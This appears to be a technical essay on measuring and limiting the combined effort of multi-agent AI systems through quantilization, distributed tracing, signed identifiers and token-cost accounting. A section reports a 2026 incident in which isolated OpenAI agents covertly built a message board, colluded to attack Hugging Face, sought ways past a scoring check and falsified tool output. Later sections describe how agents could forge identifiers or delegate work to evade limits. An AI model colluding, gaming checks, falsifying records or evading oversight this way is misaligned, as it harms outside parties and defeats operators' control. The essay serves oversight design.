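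Limiting each step separately fails when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose something goes wrong only if a system takes an unusual option at each of six steps, and the trusted process takes each of these options independently a tenth of the time. The trusted process then takes all six once in a million runs. If these options happen to rank highest at every step, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will take all six every time. The combination is then a million times as likely as under the trusted process, even though no single option is more than ten times as likely.

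Selecting among the components' outputs also weakens the bound. If eight workers each pick a report from the top 10%, and the orchestrator keeps the best of the eight, a report can become up to 80 times as likely as under the base distribution. An operator who checked only the workers would measure a factor of ten.

Applying the quantilizer to whole plans would fix the six-step problem, because no complete sequence could then become more than ten times as likely. This requires a base distribution for everything the system does from start to finish, including the work it delegates. An operator would need good records of the whole system to estimate this distribution.

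*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting the amount of optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. According to the paper, this would probably reduce performance significantly and is unlikely to be worthwhile. The paper also describes training a model without any updates based on outcomes beyond a short time horizon, as a way to avoid long-range optimization without hurting short-range performance. This can change what a component learns to aim for, but it doesn't limit how long a system built from such components keeps running.

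A quantilizer isn't always the right choice, even for one decision. *when to use quantilization* considers a case in which actions may turn out much better than expected but can fall short only by a fixed amount. Always picking the action with the highest expected value, or imitating the trusted process, can then work better than quantilizing. Which of these two is better depends partly on how large the shortfall could be. Quantilizing is useful when mistakes could be very bad and the base distribution makes them rare.

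*Embedded Agency* gives a further reason to be wary of tests on single components in its discussion of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimizes for it. The law's several forms tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. Adversarial forms, in which another optimizer exploits the measure, come last. A component's good behavior under 3 bits of selection may therefore be weak evidence of how a system that applies 18 bits will behave.

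### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately at OpenAI worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published their findings on August 26, after spending six days at OpenAI over three visits.

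OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer security tests, many of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but on the evening of July 8, one of them started an unsanctioned message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of a shared effort to learn how the tests were scored.

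Each agent had its own budget. Some budgets were large enough for an agent to run for many days, but OpenAI had the figures removed from the published report. Wijk and colleagues note that most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were only 3 million, the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed would contain about 4 billion tokens.

One agent's work continued after its budget ran out. About ten hours after the board started, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer, in some cases through other agents. Coordinators also looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments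 that might end their runs, and the other agents received the findings. An agent working alone couldn't have used this method, because it would have stopped before it could use what it learned.

The investigators' own work shows how misleading a partial record can be. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant agent activity. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and found a likely author among their transcripts for 99 of them. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Getting to that point cost about $400,000 in API credits, because they needed AI agents to read most of the material.

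Those AI agents were often unreliable, and the investigators could check only some of their work. OpenAI set the date range, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Many transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained tool output that agents had falsified in small tests. An operator should therefore keep usage records where the agents can't change them.

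The incident did not test a limit on combined effort, and the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the findings don't establish whether such a limit would have stopped the attack.

If the ceiling had applied to each test as a separate root request, it would have divided the effort of 1,200 cooperating agents among hundreds of totals. If it had applied to the whole experiment as one root request, the cooperating group would have been a small part of a total that included tens of thousands of agents, most of which had nothing to do with the board. A record of which agents were exchanging messages would have revealed the group much more directly than either kind of total.

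### When the sum overstates the result

Even a complete total can overstate what a system achieved. Suppose that in the contract example two workers fail halfway through and have to start again. This adds 12 calls and 360,000 tokens without improving the report. Suppose also that each of the 96 worker calls in the original run starts by reading the same 10,000 tokens of instructions. Those repeated instructions account for 960,000 tokens, or 30% of the run's total. An operator has to count all of this as effort, but doubling it would not double the useful work.

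Workers can also duplicate one another's efforts. Two workers may research the same supplier because neither has seen the other's notes. Preventing this takes coordination, which also uses tokens. In a system with hundreds of workers, messages about who should do what can become a substantial part of the work.

All of this happened in the Hugging Face incident. The main coordinating agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing one another's plans, which sometimes worked and sometimes led to conflict. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks on their tests. But they believed a second check would reject those answers, and they spent days looking for a way around it, although OpenAI had never implemented that check, according to Wijk and colleagues.

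By July 13 the agents still hadn't found a general way past the check they imagined. The investigators believe the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone, but say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Someone who judged the group by its token count would have badly overestimated its progress towards its own goal, but not the harm it did along the way.

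Counting the wrong unit makes the exaggeration worse. The board's storage held about 1.2 million entries that looked like messages, but about 87% of them were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split up to send. A later reconstruction from the transcripts produced about 110,000 messages, which the investigators think is too many because it includes duplicates and messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

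Operators can deal with much of this by labelling effort as they record it. Retries, rejected candidates and coordination messages all belong in the total, because they cost money and use up the limit. Listing each of them separately lets an operator see whether a system that has doubled its token use is completing twice as much work or spending the extra tokens on overhead such as retries.

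## Tracing each call to the request that caused it

To add up the optimization a composite system applies to a request, an operator has to know which calls belong to that request. Engineers who ran large websites faced the same problem long before language models. Their solution, distributed tracing, works for composite systems with a few additions.

### How tracing works

A Google search may need thousands of machines running many different services. When a search was slow, engineers could see the total delay but often couldn't tell which service had caused it, partly because every service was handling other searches at the same time. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find the cause of such delays.

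Dapper gives each incoming request a random number, called the trace identifier. Every program that does work for the request writes a record called a trace span. The span contains the trace identifier, the start and end times of the work, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that caused it. The span for the original request has no parent. All the spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, and their parent identifiers link them into a tree.

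Five trace spans from the contract comparison might look like this:

| Trace span | Own identifier | Parent | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare eight contracts | a1 | none | – |
| Planning call 1 | b1 | a1 | 30,000 |
| Worker 3 | c3 | a1 | – |
| Worker 3, call 1 | d1 | c3 | 30,000 |
| Merging call 1 | e1 | a1 | 30,000 |

The complete trace has 115 spans: one for the request, one for each of the eight workers and one for each of the 106 calls. Adding up the tokens for all the calls gives 3.18 million, and including only the calls below worker 3 gives that worker's total of 360,000.

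The identifiers have to be passed along with the work. Dapper keeps the current trace and trace-span identifiers in a small bundle of data called the trace context. If a program puts a task aside for later, Dapper stores the context with the task and restores it when the task runs. If one program calls another over the network, Dapper sends the context with the message. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries, so Google could build this into those libraries and most developers didn't have to change their own code.

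Companies that don't share Google's libraries need a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one, called Trace Context, in 2020. It defines a header, a line of metadata that accompanies a web request. The header contains a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, the 16-digit identifier of the caller's trace span, and a few flags, one of which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace. A service that receives the header creates its own trace span with the caller's as the parent, and puts the new span's identifier in the header of any request it sends.

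Some systems instead use the timing of messages to infer which ones belong to the same request. This requires no changes to the programs, but Sigelman and colleagues note that it needs more data and is less precise. It may be good enough for finding a slow service, but it is a poor way to decide when a request has reached its limit, since a wrong guess would count one customer's calls against another customer's request.

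### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for traces and other records of what programs do. Its older conventions cover activity such as web requests and database queries and have no field for a token count. In April 2024, the project formed a group to write conventions for generative AI, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. The group started with model calls and later added agents and tools, including tools that models reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting models to tools.

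OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides fields for the model requested in a call, the model that answered, the provider's identifier for the response, and the number of input and output tokens. Separate fields show how many input tokens the provider read from or wrote to its cache of earlier input. The main input count should already include these tokens, so adding them again will overstate usage. Another field gives the number of candidate responses requested in one call, which is useful for counting selection bits. Recording the text of prompts and responses is optional because the text may contain private information.

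OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds trace spans for creating an agent and for giving it work. These can include the agent's name, identifier and version, a conversation identifier, and token counts. Another type of span covers running a tool. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in May that, since version 1.41.0, the name of a tool span must include the tool's name. The same version added a count of reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it answers.

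For a model call, the conventions strictly require only the type of operation and the provider. They only recommend token counts, so a library can follow the conventions and still produce a tree of calls that looks complete but contains no token counts. An operator should check that the counts are present before relying on them.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry as a whole has reached the highest maturity level of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, but both documents for AI carried the status "Development". According to Datadog, version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page, *Moved*, confirms the move. The new repository's front page listed no releases in early June, and Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that there was still no official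 release on August 21.

OpenTelemetry has asked libraries that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions to keep doing so by default and to offer newer versions as an option. Two components of the same product may therefore record the same kind of call differently, which matters for any meter built on the conventions. Datadog describes a new OpenTelemetry component that helps by translating two other popular formats into the official one. It is still wise to store the convention version with each record and to check the token sum after every library update.

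### Building the trace

The identifier should exist before any model reads the request. Intake, the program that receives the lawyer's question, creates a random trace identifier and stores it with the lawyer's name and the time. A question from another company's software may already have a trace identifier. It is safer for Intake to create a new one and keep the other as a reference, because the customer could otherwise send 200 separate requests under one identifier or divide one job among 200. The W3C standard allows a service to restart a trace this way.

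Every model call goes through a gateway, a program that sits between the system and the model providers. The gateway, not the agents, holds the providers' keys, the passwords for making calls. It refuses any call without a trace identifier and forwards the rest. When the response comes back, the gateway copies the provider's token counts into a log that the agents cannot change.

The gateway needs only the trace identifier to compute the total. If the orchestrator's code fails to record which worker made a call, the tree has a gap but the total is still correct.

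Many orchestrators put tasks in a queue, where each waits for a free worker. The worker may run on a different machine an hour later, when the orchestrator no longer has the request in memory, so the orchestrator has to store the trace context in the queued message. The context should go in a separate field from the instructions the model reads, because a model might drop or garble a 32-digit identifier when it rewrites its instructions for another worker.

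Each run of a scheduled job should be a root request with its own trace identifier and a link to the request that created the schedule. If the lawyer asks for the comparison every night, a single trace for the whole year would never close, and a limit meant for one comparison would run out within days. With separate traces, the operator can limit each night's run and still follow the links to add up the year's 1.16 billion tokens. If a run creates another schedule, that schedule's runs link back to it in the same way. Sigelman and colleagues met a similar problem with large batch jobs, which had no user request behind them, and concluded that someone has to choose a meaningful unit of work and attach the trace identifier to it.

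A trace should stay open after the system delivers its answer, because a meter that stops at delivery would miss any work still running. Sigelman and colleagues found that many programs at Google replied before all the work they had started was finished, which is one reason Dapper collects its records separately from the replies.

### What breaks a trace

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save time and storage. Dapper's first production version kept one trace in 1,024. This was enough for high-traffic services, because any pattern worth noticing would appear thousands of times. Dapper also records each trace's sampling probability, so an analyst can estimate a monthly total from the sample. But enforcing a limit on a single request requires that request's own trace. At Dapper's original rate, a company that runs 2,000 contract comparisons a month would keep about two traces,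 and a run that loops for hours would have a 99.9% chance of not being recorded.

The reasons for sampling are much weaker for AI calls. Tracing every request in one Google search cluster increased the average delay by about 16%. But a search takes a fraction of a second, while model calls commonly take seconds or minutes. Dapper's records averaged 426 bytes per trace span, so 115 of them would take up about 49 kilobytes. AI trace spans may have more fields, but without the prompts they are still small. Sigelman and colleagues say that services with dozens of requests per second can trace all of them. An operator who needs to save space can sample the text of prompts and responses and keep every token count. The gateway should also log usage when the flag in the W3C header indicates that the caller isn't recording.

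A break in the chain of identifiers is harder to prevent. Even at Google, 40 C++ applications and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed developers to pass the context along by hand. Composite systems can also lose the chain because their components often communicate in ordinary text. An agent may write "someone should check contract 9" in a shared file, and a program that watches the file may start a worker in response. No standard library will carry the trace context across that step, but the software that manages the files can do so by storing the writer's trace identifier with each file and passing it to anything the file triggers.

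A worker that has lost its context may make calls with no identifier, which the gateway will detect. It may also start a new trace, as many libraries do by default when they find no context. Its calls then look like a small, properly traced request, with no link to the request that caused them. So only intake and the scheduler should be able to create root requests, and the gateway should reject identifiers from anywhere else.

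Calls under other keys never reach the gateway. A developer may leave a personal key in a script, or a tool may come with its own model subscription. An agent that can read files may find such a key and use it. Sigelman and colleagues could only estimate how many of Google's programs supported tracing, because the tracing system has no record of a program that produces no traces. An operator can block direct connections to model providers from the machines that run agents and keep a list of every key the company pays for.

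The trace also usually stops at the boundary with another organization. The company can send its trace context to the outside legal research service that makes 200 model calls for one answer, but the service may ignore it or start its own trace. Even if the service continues the company's trace, its records stay on its own servers. The company then has one trace span for the whole request, with a start time and an end time. A contract can require the service to return its token count with each answer. The operator should store that count separately from the gateway's figures because the company did not measure it.

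### Signed identifiers

So far the gateway has accepted whatever identifier arrives with a call. If agents can write that identifier themselves, an agent close to its limit could make up a new one. To prevent this, intake signs each identifier it creates by computing a code from the identifier and a secret key. The gateway refuses any call whose code doesn't match.

The type of signature determines who can check the code. In the simpler type, intake and the gateway share a secret. This is fast and works well within one company, but anyone who can check a code can also forge one, so the company can't give the secret to an outside supplier. In a public-key signature, intake signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The legal research service could then confirm that a request came from the company. The W3C header has a fixed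 format with no room for a signature, so the signature has to go in another header.

A valid signature shows that intake created the identifier, but the call may still serve a different request, because a worker that can read another request's identifier can copy it along with its signature. The gateway can make this harder by giving each worker its own credential that expires quickly and works only from that worker's machine. A simpler precaution is to have the program that runs the agent attach the identifier, so the agent never sees it.

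An agent can get around all of these measures by persuading another agent to do its work. In the Hugging Face incident, coordinating agents persuaded others to run experiments for them. Each experiment would have had the genuine identifier of the agent that agreed to run it, so an investigator would have to read the messages to see whose purposes the work served.

### Who called whom, and whose data influenced what

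A trace is a graph of which component called which, while a data graph shows which information went into which results. The two overlap a great deal because an orchestrator usually sends data to the workers it starts and reads what they return, but they can also differ. If Monday's run saves notes that Tuesday's run reads, data passes between two runs that never called each other. An orchestrator can also start a worker and discard its report unread, in which case the call has no influence on the answer.

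In 2013, the W3C published PROV (short for provenance), a standard vocabulary for graphs of data. It has three basic types of item: an entity is a thing such as a file or a report, an activity is something that happens over a period of time, and an agent is a person, organization or program that bears responsibility. Among the relations between them, an activity can use or generate an entity, and one entity can derive from another. In these terms, Monday's run generated the notes and Tuesday's run used them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza et al., 2025) extends the vocabulary to AI agents. It puts prompts and responses in the same graph as the rest of a workflow, so that someone can trace a mistake back through the agents that passed it on.

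Effort should be added up over the graph of calls, because each call appears there once, under the request that caused it. The graph of data is better for finding groups of runs that work together, such as agents exchanging messages on a board, and for finding everything a faulty document may have affected.

Records of data use tend to overstate influence. If a worker reads ten files and bases its report on one, the log will list all ten as used. PROV can also express the narrower claim that the report derived from that one file, but someone has to judge whether it did, and nobody can reliably tell from a language model's output. If every run reads from and writes to the same folder, then after a few months almost every result will be connected to almost every earlier run. The graph stays more useful if it records the particular files or passages that went into each prompt rather than access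 to the whole folder.

### Calls that serve several requests

Suppose the lawyer's colleague asks for a summary of one of the contracts while the comparison is running. The system detects the overlap and makes one call of 30,000 tokens that serves both requests. A trace span has only one parent, so a simple meter will attribute the whole call to one lawyer's request. Sigelman and colleagues describe the same fault in Dapper, where it appeared when programs saved up disk writes from several requests and carried them out together. In OpenTelemetry, a span can link to other traces in addition to its parent, so one record can identify both requests.

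The operator still has to decide how many of the call's tokens to count toward each request. Counting all of them toward both requests adds 30,000 tokens to each total, or 60,000 altogether, although the provider bills for only 30,000. Splitting them evenly adds 15,000 to each total, so the sum matches the bill.

Counting a shared call in full toward each request is the cautious choice for enforcing a limit. Either request would have needed the call without the other, and neither can lower its total by sharing. Splitting a 30,000-token call evenly among 100 requests adds only 300 tokens to each, and a process that spread itself over many requests could use this to stay far below its limits. Splitting is better for invoices, where the departments' charges should add up to what the company paid.

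An equal split can be unfair if one request accounts for most of the work. Suppose the shared call contains 5,000 tokens of common instructions, 20,000 for the comparison and 5,000 for the summary, with an output too short to matter. Splitting the total in proportion to each request's own material assigns 24,000 tokens to the comparison and 6,000 to the summary. Separate calls would have used 25,000 and 10,000. Those two figures add up to 35,000, more than the 30,000 actually used, but they are reasonable to count against a limit when counting the full 30,000 for each request seems too harsh.

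The gateway can log the call once, with a list of the requests it served and the tokens that belong to each. The operator can use this record to calculate either kind of charge later.

### Checking coverage against the bill

An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) points out in a post on missing data. The provider's bill can tell these apart, because the provider counts tokens whether or not the company traces them. Coverage compares the two:

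coverage = traced usage / usage the provider billed

Suppose the contract comparison is the only job the company meant to run one day. The provider bills for 3.6 million tokens, but the trace contains only 3.18 million, so coverage is 88%. The operator has to find out what used the other 420,000 tokens, which would be 14 calls of the usual size.

If the provider supplies a list of individual calls, the operator can match its response identifiers against the gateway's log and examine the 14 left over. If it supplies only totals, breaking them down by key, model and hour will narrow the search. Suppose 12 of the calls came from a ninth worker, which the orchestrator started as a replacement and which never received the trace identifier. The other two came from a developer testing a prompt with the company's key. Only the worker's calls belong to the comparison, and they raise its total to 3.54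 million tokens. Scaling the trace up to match the bill would have counted the developer's tests as part of the lawyer's request.

The two records can also differ when no calls are missing. If a connection fails before the token counts arrive, the provider may bill for a response that the gateway logged as zero tokens. The provider's day may end at a different hour from the company's, or the two may count cached input or reasoning tokens differently. An operator can correct for these differences after finding them, but they may not explain the whole gap.

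High coverage over a long period can hide a large gap in one place. If the company uses 600 million tokens in a month and traces 98% of them, the untraced 12 million could be a small share of every request or the whole of one runaway job. Calculating coverage for each day and each key makes the runaway job much easier to see. Coverage above 100% usually means the meter counted something twice. Coverage of exactly 100% can still be wrong, because a missing worker and a duplicated one can cancel out.

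The bill can also be incomplete. If a tool uses a model under a key the operator has forgotten, its tokens are missing from both the trace and the bill, and coverage looks perfect. The operator therefore needs the bills for every account the company pays for. Even these omit calls to models on the company's own machines and calls that an outside service makes under a flat subscription. Coverage also can't reveal a call the meter assigned to the wrong request, because that call still counts as traced. Operators can look for such errors by planting calls whose origin they know.

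## Adding up tokens, compute and money

A complete trace gives an operator the token count for each of the 106 calls in the contract comparison. The total, 3.18 million, counts all tokens equally, although some require far more computation and cost far more than others.

### Why tokens are not one unit

Each model has a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The same contract might be 10,000 tokens for one model and 13,000 for another, even though the second model does no more of the task. The differences tend to be larger for program code and for languages other than English.

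*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) estimates input tokens from the length of each request in bytes. In a set of deliberately difficult tests with OpenAI's models, the estimate was never too low. With Anthropic's models, the true count was up to 1.88 times the estimate when requests contained complicated tool descriptions. Khan therefore doubled the estimate for Anthropic's models, and warns that a change of tokenizer would invalidate the calibration.

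Models also differ in size. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and using 500 billion of them to process a token takes roughly 100 times as much arithmetic as using 5 billion.

Even within one model, tokens fall into several classes. The model can process many input tokens at once, but it writes output tokens one after another, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Providers typically charge several times as much for output as for input. Reasoning tokens are also output, although customers usually can't see them. Input is cheaper when a call begins with the same text as an earlier call, because the provider can reuse cached intermediate results.

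Suppose the 3.18 million tokens in the contract comparison consist of 1.1 million uncached input tokens, 1.5 million cached input tokens and 580,000 output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

### What providers report

Providers use similar names for different quantities. Anthropic's input count excludes cached tokens, while OpenAI's includes them. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a request asks a question about the cached text of *Pride and Prejudice*. The input count is 21, and a separate field gives the count of the other 188,086 tokens. Under OpenAI's convention, the same request would have an input count of 188,107. An operator who treats the two providers' counts alike will either leave out Anthropic's cached tokens or count OpenAI's twice. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to use the provider's total where there is one, and otherwise to add up the separate input fields.

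Reasoning tokens cause similar confusion. OpenAI counts them as output tokens and charges the output rate for them, according to an answer on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. A response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer therefore costs about as much as 3,300 tokens of visible text. The difference can be much larger for short answers. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user asked a model to say hello world and got a two-word answer that used 214 output tokens, 192 of them for reasoning.

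Other providers have used different rules. Saplin, in *Grok 3 API*, found that xAI left reasoning tokens out of its output count, so a customer had to add the two figures. That test is old, so xAI may have changed its rule since. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user reported a response from Google's Gemini with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The remaining 142 were presumably reasoning tokens, but no field identified them.

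The gateway can deal with this by converting every report into classes that don't overlap: uncached input, input read from the cache, input written to the cache, reasoning, and visible output. It should also keep the original report and check that the classes add up to the provider's total. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a customer couldn't tell whether the counts for cache reads and cache writes included some of the same tokens. If they did, adding them would overstate the input.

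### What customers cannot check

Customers must trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (2025) notes that these tokens often account for most of the cost. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a dishonest provider could inflate the count: reporting tokens the model never produced, or padding the reasoning with text that doesn't improve the answer. It raises the same concern about hidden calls in services that run agents. Researchers have proposed audits, including one in *CoIn*, but *Token Inflation* (2026) argues that such audits cannot guarantee accurate counts while the provider controls the evidence.

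Counts can also be wrong by accident. In July 2026, a customer reported in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the response to a request for a single chess move listed 466,818 output tokens but only 21,064 reasoning tokens. The visible answer was four characters long.

A second customer tried a smaller case. The model produced 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and a four-character answer, but the reported output was 18,124 tokens. The customers concluded that something was adding the running total of reasoning tokens again after each piece. If the seven pieces were equal, those running totals would add up to 14,496. Adding the 3,624 reasoning tokens and about 4 for the answer gives the reported 18,124.

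The first customer also compared the reported counts with how long the calls took. If the counts had been real, the worst call would have produced about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds. The reasoning counts gave a rate of 60 to 92 tokens per second for every call. An OpenAI employee passed the reports to a support team, but by late July the company had not confirmed the cause in the thread.

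The customer calculated that the bill matched the inflated counts to within a tenth of a cent. Comparing a trace with the bill would have shown perfect coverage, because both used the same count. To catch an error like this, an operator needs other evidence, such as how long the call took or the length of the visible answer.

### Converting tokens to money

Money is the easiest common unit because providers publish a price for each class. The prices below are illustrative and, for simplicity, omit any extra charge for writing to the cache.

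| Class | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 1,100,000 | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| Cached input | 1,500,000 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Output | 580,000 | $20.00 | $11.60 |
| Whole system | 3,180,000 | | $16.60 |

Output makes up 18% of the tokens and 70% of the cost. If the cache had failed and all input had cost the full price, the bill for the same 3.18 million tokens would have been $22.00.

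Some providers charge extra for cache writes. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. Storing a passage for five minutes and reading it once therefore costs 1.35 times the normal input price, compared with twice the normal price for processing it two times without caching. If no later call reads the passage, storing it for five minutes adds 25% to its input cost and saves nothing.

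A total in money can also include things that tokens don't measure, such as fees for web searches and rented machines. But prices reflect business decisions as well as effort. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists new prices from July 30, 2026, of $12 per million output tokens for the mid-range model, Terra, and $1.20 for the cheapest, Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's price fell by roughly 80%. A run on Luna would therefore have cost about a fifth as much after the cut, even if the model did the same work.

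Dollar figures from software can also differ from the bill. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, normally calculates costs on the computer running it, using a price table that came with the software. In *Track cost and usage*, Anthropic warns that this estimate can be inaccurate when prices change or the software doesn't recognize a model, and tells developers not to use it to bill their own customers. An operator who stores the token counts, prices and date with each record can recalculate the cost later.

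### Estimating arithmetic operations

Compute is closer to the physical work. The usual estimate for running a language model is:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The factor of 2 comes from the two operations the model does with each active parameter, multiplying it by a number and adding the result to a running sum. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token, so the active number can be much smaller than the total.

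If the model in the contract comparison has 49 billion active parameters, processing the 1.68 million tokens of uncached input and output takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. This estimate leaves out the 1.5 million cached tokens because the model doesn't process them again.

It also leaves out most of the computation in attention, in which each new token draws on the tokens before it. In a standard design, this takes about 4 × layers × width × (number of earlier tokens) operations per new token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 would have roughly 49 billion parameters. For that model, attention would add about half the basic estimate with 25,000 earlier tokens and about four times the basic estimate with 200,000.

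Cached tokens add to the computation for attention, because new tokens still attend to them. If the 106 calls are all alike and each begins with its cached text, a new token has about 22,000 tokens before it on average. Attention then raises the total to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Some models limit how far back each token can attend, which reduces this computation.

The larger difficulty is that many commercial providers don't disclose the size of their models. If an operator knows only that a model has between 20 billion and 200 billion active parameters, the basic estimate for the contract comparison could range from 6.7 × 10¹⁶ to 6.7 × 10¹⁷. Providers may also do work that usage reports omit, such as having a small model draft text that a large one checks and partly discards.

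For a system that uses only one model, the basic formula multiplies the number of processed tokens by a constant, so it ranks runs in the same order as a plain count of those tokens. It becomes useful when a system combines models of very different sizes and the operator knows roughly what those sizes are.

### Counting each call once

A component's total can be exclusive, covering only its own calls, or inclusive, also covering the calls of everything it started. The orchestrator in the contract comparison has an exclusive total of 300,000 tokens and an inclusive total of 3.18 million. If its recorded total is already inclusive, adding the workers' 2.88 million counts them twice and gives 6.06 million, nearly double the true figure.

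Deeper trees make the error worse. Suppose every trace span has an inclusive total and a program adds them all. Each call by a worker is then counted three times, in its own span, the worker's and the root's, while each call by the orchestrator is counted twice. The sum is 9.24 million tokens. Adding up only the records of individual model calls is safer, with the inclusive total at the root as a check.

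The Claude Agent SDK reports both kinds of total in the same message. The `usage` field covers only the main agent, while the cost and per-model figures also include any subagents it starts. If the contract comparison ran on this SDK with the eight workers as subagents, `usage` would cover the orchestrator's 300,000 tokens and the per-model figures would total 3.18 million. Anthropic recommends using the per-model figures to count tokens for a whole tree of agents.

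Two other features of the toolkit can lead to double counting. When the model uses several tools in one response, the toolkit can produce several messages with the same identifier and token counts, and a program should count only one of them. The total for a resumed session also includes earlier spending. If a session costs $3 and someone resumes it for another $2 of work, the second result is $5, and adding the two results gives $8 instead of the correct $5. Before version 2.1.277, the total for a session resumed through the toolkit started again from zero, so adding the results is correct for records from those earlier versions.

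### Calls that fail or stop early

Software often repeats a failed call automatically. The worker's code then receives one successful response, although the provider may have processed the request two or three times. Each attempt needs its own record under the same trace identifier.

Khan collected 110 public reports and requests about spending in AI agent software and classed 63 as confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110. A second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with Khan's grouping, and Khan does not claim that the collection shows how common each problem is. Still, it suggests that a total that omits retries can hide the runs an operator most needs to see.

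Interrupted responses are harder to count. Many systems stream a response, receiving it piece by piece as the model writes it. The final token count usually arrives at the end, and Khan notes that it may never arrive if the customer cancels the stream. The operator can estimate the visible output from the text received, but not the hidden reasoning. The record should mark the figure as an estimate until someone can compare it with the bill.

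When the Claude Agent SDK crashes, its last result may contain zeros for every cost, even if the software had already collected counts. A developer can use the totals from an earlier result in the same run, if there is one. Otherwise, the developer can recover only the main agent's input and cache tokens from earlier messages. The subagents' tokens are lost, and so is the output count, because those messages contain only a placeholder recorded before the model wrote its response.

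A provider can charge for output even when its usage record lists no output tokens. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, a customer described several batches of requests from April 2026 that had failed or made no progress before the customer cancelled them. The usage record listed no output tokens, but OpenAI's cost report included $185.99 for output and $26.41 for input. The customer suspected a billing error, but the model may have done work that it never delivered. The usage record isn't enough to tell which happened.

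### Work done by tools

If a tool calls a model through the gateway, each call already has its own record. The tool may also return a total with its answer, but that total includes the recorded calls, so adding it would count them twice. If the tool's calls don't go through the gateway, the returned total should be added once.

Ordinary programs can replace millions of model calls. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) gave AI agents jobs with 2.6 to 5.6 million items each, such as judging how well products matched shoppers' searches. Calling a large model for every item would have far exceeded the budget. Each agent could instead write a program or train a small model and run it on a graphics processor (GPU).

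On the product-search job, each Claude Opus 5 run cost $26.28 on average. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate that asking the same model about each of the 2.62 million pairs of searches and products would have cost $17,273. The cheaper method kept about 82% of the score. In nearly all the experiments, the finished programs made no model calls, so applying them to millions of items added nothing to the token total.

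They could still use a great deal of computation. Nvidia rates the A100, the type of GPU used in these experiments, at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, it would perform about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations in ten hours, more than 20 times the basic estimate for the contract comparison. The operator's records of processor time should therefore also include GPU time and the type of machine.

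### One figure or several

All the token-based totals so far are weighted sums of the same three counts. *Agent in a Bottle* uses different weights: 1 for an uncached input token, 0.1 for a cached one and 2 for an output token. The table applies each set of weights to the contract comparison.

| Measure | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.18 |
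| Illustrative prices | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.15 |
| Basic estimate of operations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.68 |
| *Agent in a Bottle* | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.41 |

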